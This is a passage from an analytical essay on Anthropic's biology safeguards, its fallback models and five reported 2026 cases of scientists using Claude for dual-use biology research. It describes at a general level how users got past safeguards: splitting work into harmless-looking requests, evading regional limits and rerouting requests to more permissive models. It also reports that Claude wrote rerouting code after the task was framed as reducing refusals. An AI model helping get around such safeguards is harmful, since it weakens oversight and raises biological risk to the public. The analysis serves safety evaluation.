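By the release of Mythos 5.2 later in the year, life scientists could apply to the programme themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

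### When the weaker model catches up

Falling back to a second model withholds dangerous help only if that model is clearly weaker in the restricted field. The Opus line has improved so quickly that this is in doubt. In a protein-design test that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users partly because of its biology skills, scored 79.1%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. The test covers only one skill and does not measure the ability to make a weapon. Still, sending a protein-design request from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 without safeguards would have given no protection.

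Anthropic seems to have responded by restricting biology on the weaker models too. The only protein-design score it published for Opus 5.5 came from testing with safeguards off, although most of the model's other scores came from tests with safeguards on. The verification programme also offers scientists versions of Opus and Sonnet, a smaller model line, with more permissive biology safeguards. Vetted scientists would have little use for these if the ordinary versions did not restrict some of their work.

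Anthropic can also keep an older model as the fallback. In autumn 2026, its help page still listed Opus 5 for biology and the even older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. This preserves the gap in capability, but scientists who are sent to the fallback lose more each time the best models improve. Eventually, the weaker answer may be hardly more useful to them than a refusal.

### Whether the narrow scope was right

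On a favourable reading, Anthropic matched its safeguards to what its models could do, as a policy of proportionate safeguards should. In 2025, its models might have helped a novice with a known weapon but offered experts little help with a new one, so a narrow filter suited the risk. When a model could help experts, Anthropic widened the filter on that model.

A critic could reply that the narrow scope was tolerable only because the models were weak. In May 2025, Anthropic had accepted some risk from harmless-looking questions and from plans made in a single session, and both become more dangerous as the models' answers improve. If two people with Mythos 5 can do in 16 hours what graders think would otherwise take more than 70 working days, even brief access is valuable.

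Both accounts predict a broader block on Fable 5, so the block is not evidence for one over the other. The accounts differ on whether Anthropic acted in time. Its safeguards against expert attackers seem to have lagged somewhat behind its models. Red-teamers had already found Opus 4.6 useful for speeding up expert research, and several models with only the narrow block passed the protein test that Anthropic later used to explain its concern. In February, Anthropic had also not yet worked out which kinds of help would matter most to such attackers, which made it hard to know when to act.

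The case for the narrow scope is stronger for known weapons. In the June system card, Anthropic wrote that its analysis of that threat was very similar to February's, and it kept the ASL-3 classifiers as the defence. This is the company's own assessment, and a stronger model also makes each gap in those classifiers more useful to a novice. But Anthropic's reasons for the broad block don't imply that novices could now manage without sustained help. Anthropic had relied on its models being too weak to help expert teams much, and by June it no longer believed this.

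## September 2026: who was caught misusing Claude for biology

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards on the assumption that an attacker would be a novice who needs a model's help for weeks or months and gets it through a universal jailbreak. In September 2026, it described five cases in which people had used Claude for biology research that could support weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not report a jailbreak in any case.

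Anthropic described the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of that activity was hacking, surveillance, fraud and propaganda. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously shared public evidence of possible biological weapons misuse on its platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

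| Case | User | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists with civilian and military ties, served by an intermediary | A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | The classifiers blocked it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the intermediary was back within days |
| 2 | A researcher at a credible institution | Planning, data analysis and editing for research on a virus with pandemic potential | The work went ahead on Anthropic's weakest models until it banned the account |
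| 3 | A reseller's customer, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application for research on dangerous viruses | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it |
| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of natural toxins and software to optimise them, with medicines as the stated goal | The classifiers mostly did not intervene. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional limits |
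| 5 | A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins on a computer and writing progress reports | The same as in case 4 |

News coverage differed on whether the safeguards had worked. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* credits Claude with stopping the research. *Razvijali biološko oružje pomoću AI*, from the Bosnian news site Mondo, reports at least five successful bypasses. Both give the period as November 2025 to September 2026, which does not match Anthropic's dates. The two articles are partly about different safeguards. The users got past Anthropic's regional limits, which keep people in some countries from using Claude, but nobody is known to have defeated the biology classifiers. The classifiers blocked the first request and let the last three cases through largely because the work was outside their scope.

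### Getting help without a jailbreak

In 2025, Anthropic listed seven routes to sustained help. Cases 3 to 5 most resemble the last one, which is asking a series of harmless-looking questions.

The application in case 3 focused on weakening a virus, a normal step in developing vaccines, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Anthropic wrote that the work in cases 4 and 5 went ahead largely unimpeded "by design", because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. None of the three cases was a failure by that standard, but they show that a trained scientist can get a good deal of help with dual-use research without defeating the classifiers.

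These scientists may also have had nothing to disguise. A virologist can ask directly for help with a grant application, but a novice trying to learn how to build a weapon through innocent questions has to work out which questions to ask. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a novice could succeed the same way.

The researcher in case 2 used a route that was not on the 2025 list, because the list covered only ways of getting help from a guarded model. The researcher's exchanges were all with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic took this as evidence that the classifiers on its more capable models had forced the researcher onto weaker ones. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not describe any blocked attempt on a stronger model, so the researcher may have chosen the weaker models for another reason, such as price.

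Anthropic estimated that the help in this case was mostly clerical and provided limited uplift. Neither model can do biology research at an expert's level, so neither had much to offer an expert. A novice might gain more, since novices with an unguarded Sonnet 4 outscored those with only the internet in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial. The public version refuses some requests, so it would probably help a novice less than the unguarded version did.

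Outside biology, Anthropic reported clearer attempts to hide a project by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. An Iranian hacker divided work on malicious software into ordinary-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the hacker split up the work. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons spread its requests over many sessions so that no single one revealed the purpose. These cases show that real attackers use this method and that it sometimes works. However, neither involved biological weapons, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking and conventional weapons differ from its biology classifiers.

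### How long the users needed Claude

Case 2 best fits the assumption of sustained help. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about study design, interpreting results and which experiments to do first. This is far more than the "dozens of queries" Anthropic had assumed in 2025. Case 5 probably lasted for months, since the researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude.

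However, heavy use does not show that the researcher needed the help. A scientist with a laboratory and colleagues could presumably have done most of this work without a model, but more slowly. A novice might make no progress without the same help, but nobody can tell whether this is true from an expert's messages.

Case 3, by contrast, is close to the single-session threat that Anthropic had provisionally set aside in 2025. In about an hour, Opus 5 produced the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses, statistical plan and fallback strategies, all of which the customer could keep. But the plan was for research that the classifiers allowed, and the customer was applying on behalf of a laboratory with high-containment facilities. The laboratory's staff could presumably judge the plan and correct its mistakes, which a novice would find harder.

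The group in Yemen provides some evidence for both sides of this question. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic had predicted this behaviour for biology. But the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so when Anthropic banned its accounts, it kept part of what it had gained.

### Moving to another provider

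The intermediary in case 1 exposed a weakness that better classifiers for Claude could not fix. It ran a platform for dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and routed their traffic through the United States to hide its origin. Anthropic found that the platform's developers knew their academic customers disliked being blocked, so they had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model any sensitive request Claude would refuse. This fallback was meant to reach a more permissive model, unlike Fable 5's own fallback, which goes to a weaker one.

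Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The intermediary regained access within days. Within weeks, its developers were using new subscriptions under new identities, and its customers could still reach Claude through other companies whose terms allowed them not to keep records of the conversations.

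The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Anthropic said that Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developers had described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. A classifier for dangerous biology would have been unlikely to block a programming task.

This change also made the platform harder to watch, because Anthropic doesn't see sensitive requests that go straight to another company. The investigation had begun with a blocked request, which led Anthropic to the military institute and then to the intermediary. A strict safeguard at one company can therefore leave that company knowing less about the people it most wants to find, unless the other company notices them and shares what it learns.

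The research in case 1 also continued after the classifiers blocked the original application. Claude later helped edit some of the project's written results, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

Anthropic did not say whether, or how well, the competitor's model answered the redirected requests. There is some independent evidence that other chatbots might have answered them. In April 2026, SFist (2026) summarised a New York Times article in which biosecurity experts who test AI products said that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed harmful answers.

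For a novice, switching chatbots is far easier than finding a jailbreak. A jailbreak took about 50 hours in Anthropic's public challenge, but that delay offers little protection if another company's model gives similar help within minutes. Anthropic can reasonably reply that its policy concerns the risk its own models add, so blocking a request is worthwhile even when a competitor answers it. But the public then benefits less than tests of Claude alone would suggest, and the benefit depends on how many other capable models are easier to misuse.

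Several proposals would address this by looking beyond a single company. According to War on the Rocks, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, wants the US government to designate a central point for collecting information about AI risks. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also recommends physical chokepoints, such as mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening works the same way whichever model the buyer used. It would do less against established laboratories, such as the group in case 2, which probably already had samples of the virus it was studying.

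### What Anthropic could and could not detect

Anthropic described the people in the five cases as working scientists and wrote, "we do not assert that they intended harm". Some details concerned Anthropic, such as the military institute in case 1 and the request in case 5 to keep the toxins' identities vague. But a scientist might hide a location only because Claude is unavailable there, or obscure a project's details to protect unpublished work. The Soviet bioweapons programme employed thousands of researchers who did not know its real purpose, so even an honest scientist may be wrong about what a project is for.

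Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* overstates the finding by describing all 35 as potentially concerning. The search is also weak evidence about novices, because Anthropic was looking at institutions.

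Outsiders cannot check any of this, and The National (2026) quoted a user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify. Anthropic also has an interest in its conclusion that companies should offer advanced biology capabilities through programmes for vetted users, because it had announced such a programme nine days earlier. But a company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left out the intermediary's quick return and the code that Claude wrote for it.

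How Anthropic selected the five cases matters more for the assumption about novices. It chose them as the most notable and novel activity it had found, and said they were not typical misuse. A novice who openly asks for help with a known weapon, gets blocked and gives up would be neither notable nor novel. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that someone is unsophisticated, and expects its safeguards to stop most openly malicious requests. So even if novices tried to misuse Claude many times during those months, they might not appear among the five cases.

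Some novices could also have gone unnoticed. For example, if Anthropic had a 5% chance of detecting and publicly reporting any one novice's attempt, the chance that none of 20 attempts would be reported is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 45 attempts, it would be about 10%. The real chance of detection is unknown, but it is probably lower for novices in countries where Claude is available, because they don't need the resellers and disguised locations used in these cases.

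The lack of jailbreaks is just as hard to interpret. It fits Anthropic's claim that universal jailbreaks have become rare and hard to find. But a working jailbreak would not set off the classifiers, and Anthropic had put less effort into reviewing past conversations since 2025, so it is least likely to catch the people who use jailbreaks most successfully. The scientists in cases 3 to 5 also did not need a jailbreak.

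For these reasons, the cases do not refute the model of a novice attacker. That model predicts what a beginner would need to make a known weapon, and these users were experts doing something else. The cases do not confirm the model either, although one expert used Claude for weeks. They do challenge the idea that novices are the main people to worry about, because the users in the only cases Anthropic has published had training and institutional backing, and most had links to a state.

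Anthropic probably has better evidence on novices in its own records. It could publish how many users ask repeatedly for help with known weapons, how many different questions they ask, and how long they keep trying after the classifiers block them. These figures would leave out anyone who evaded detection or went to another company, but they would describe the people the ASL-3 safeguards were built to stop.
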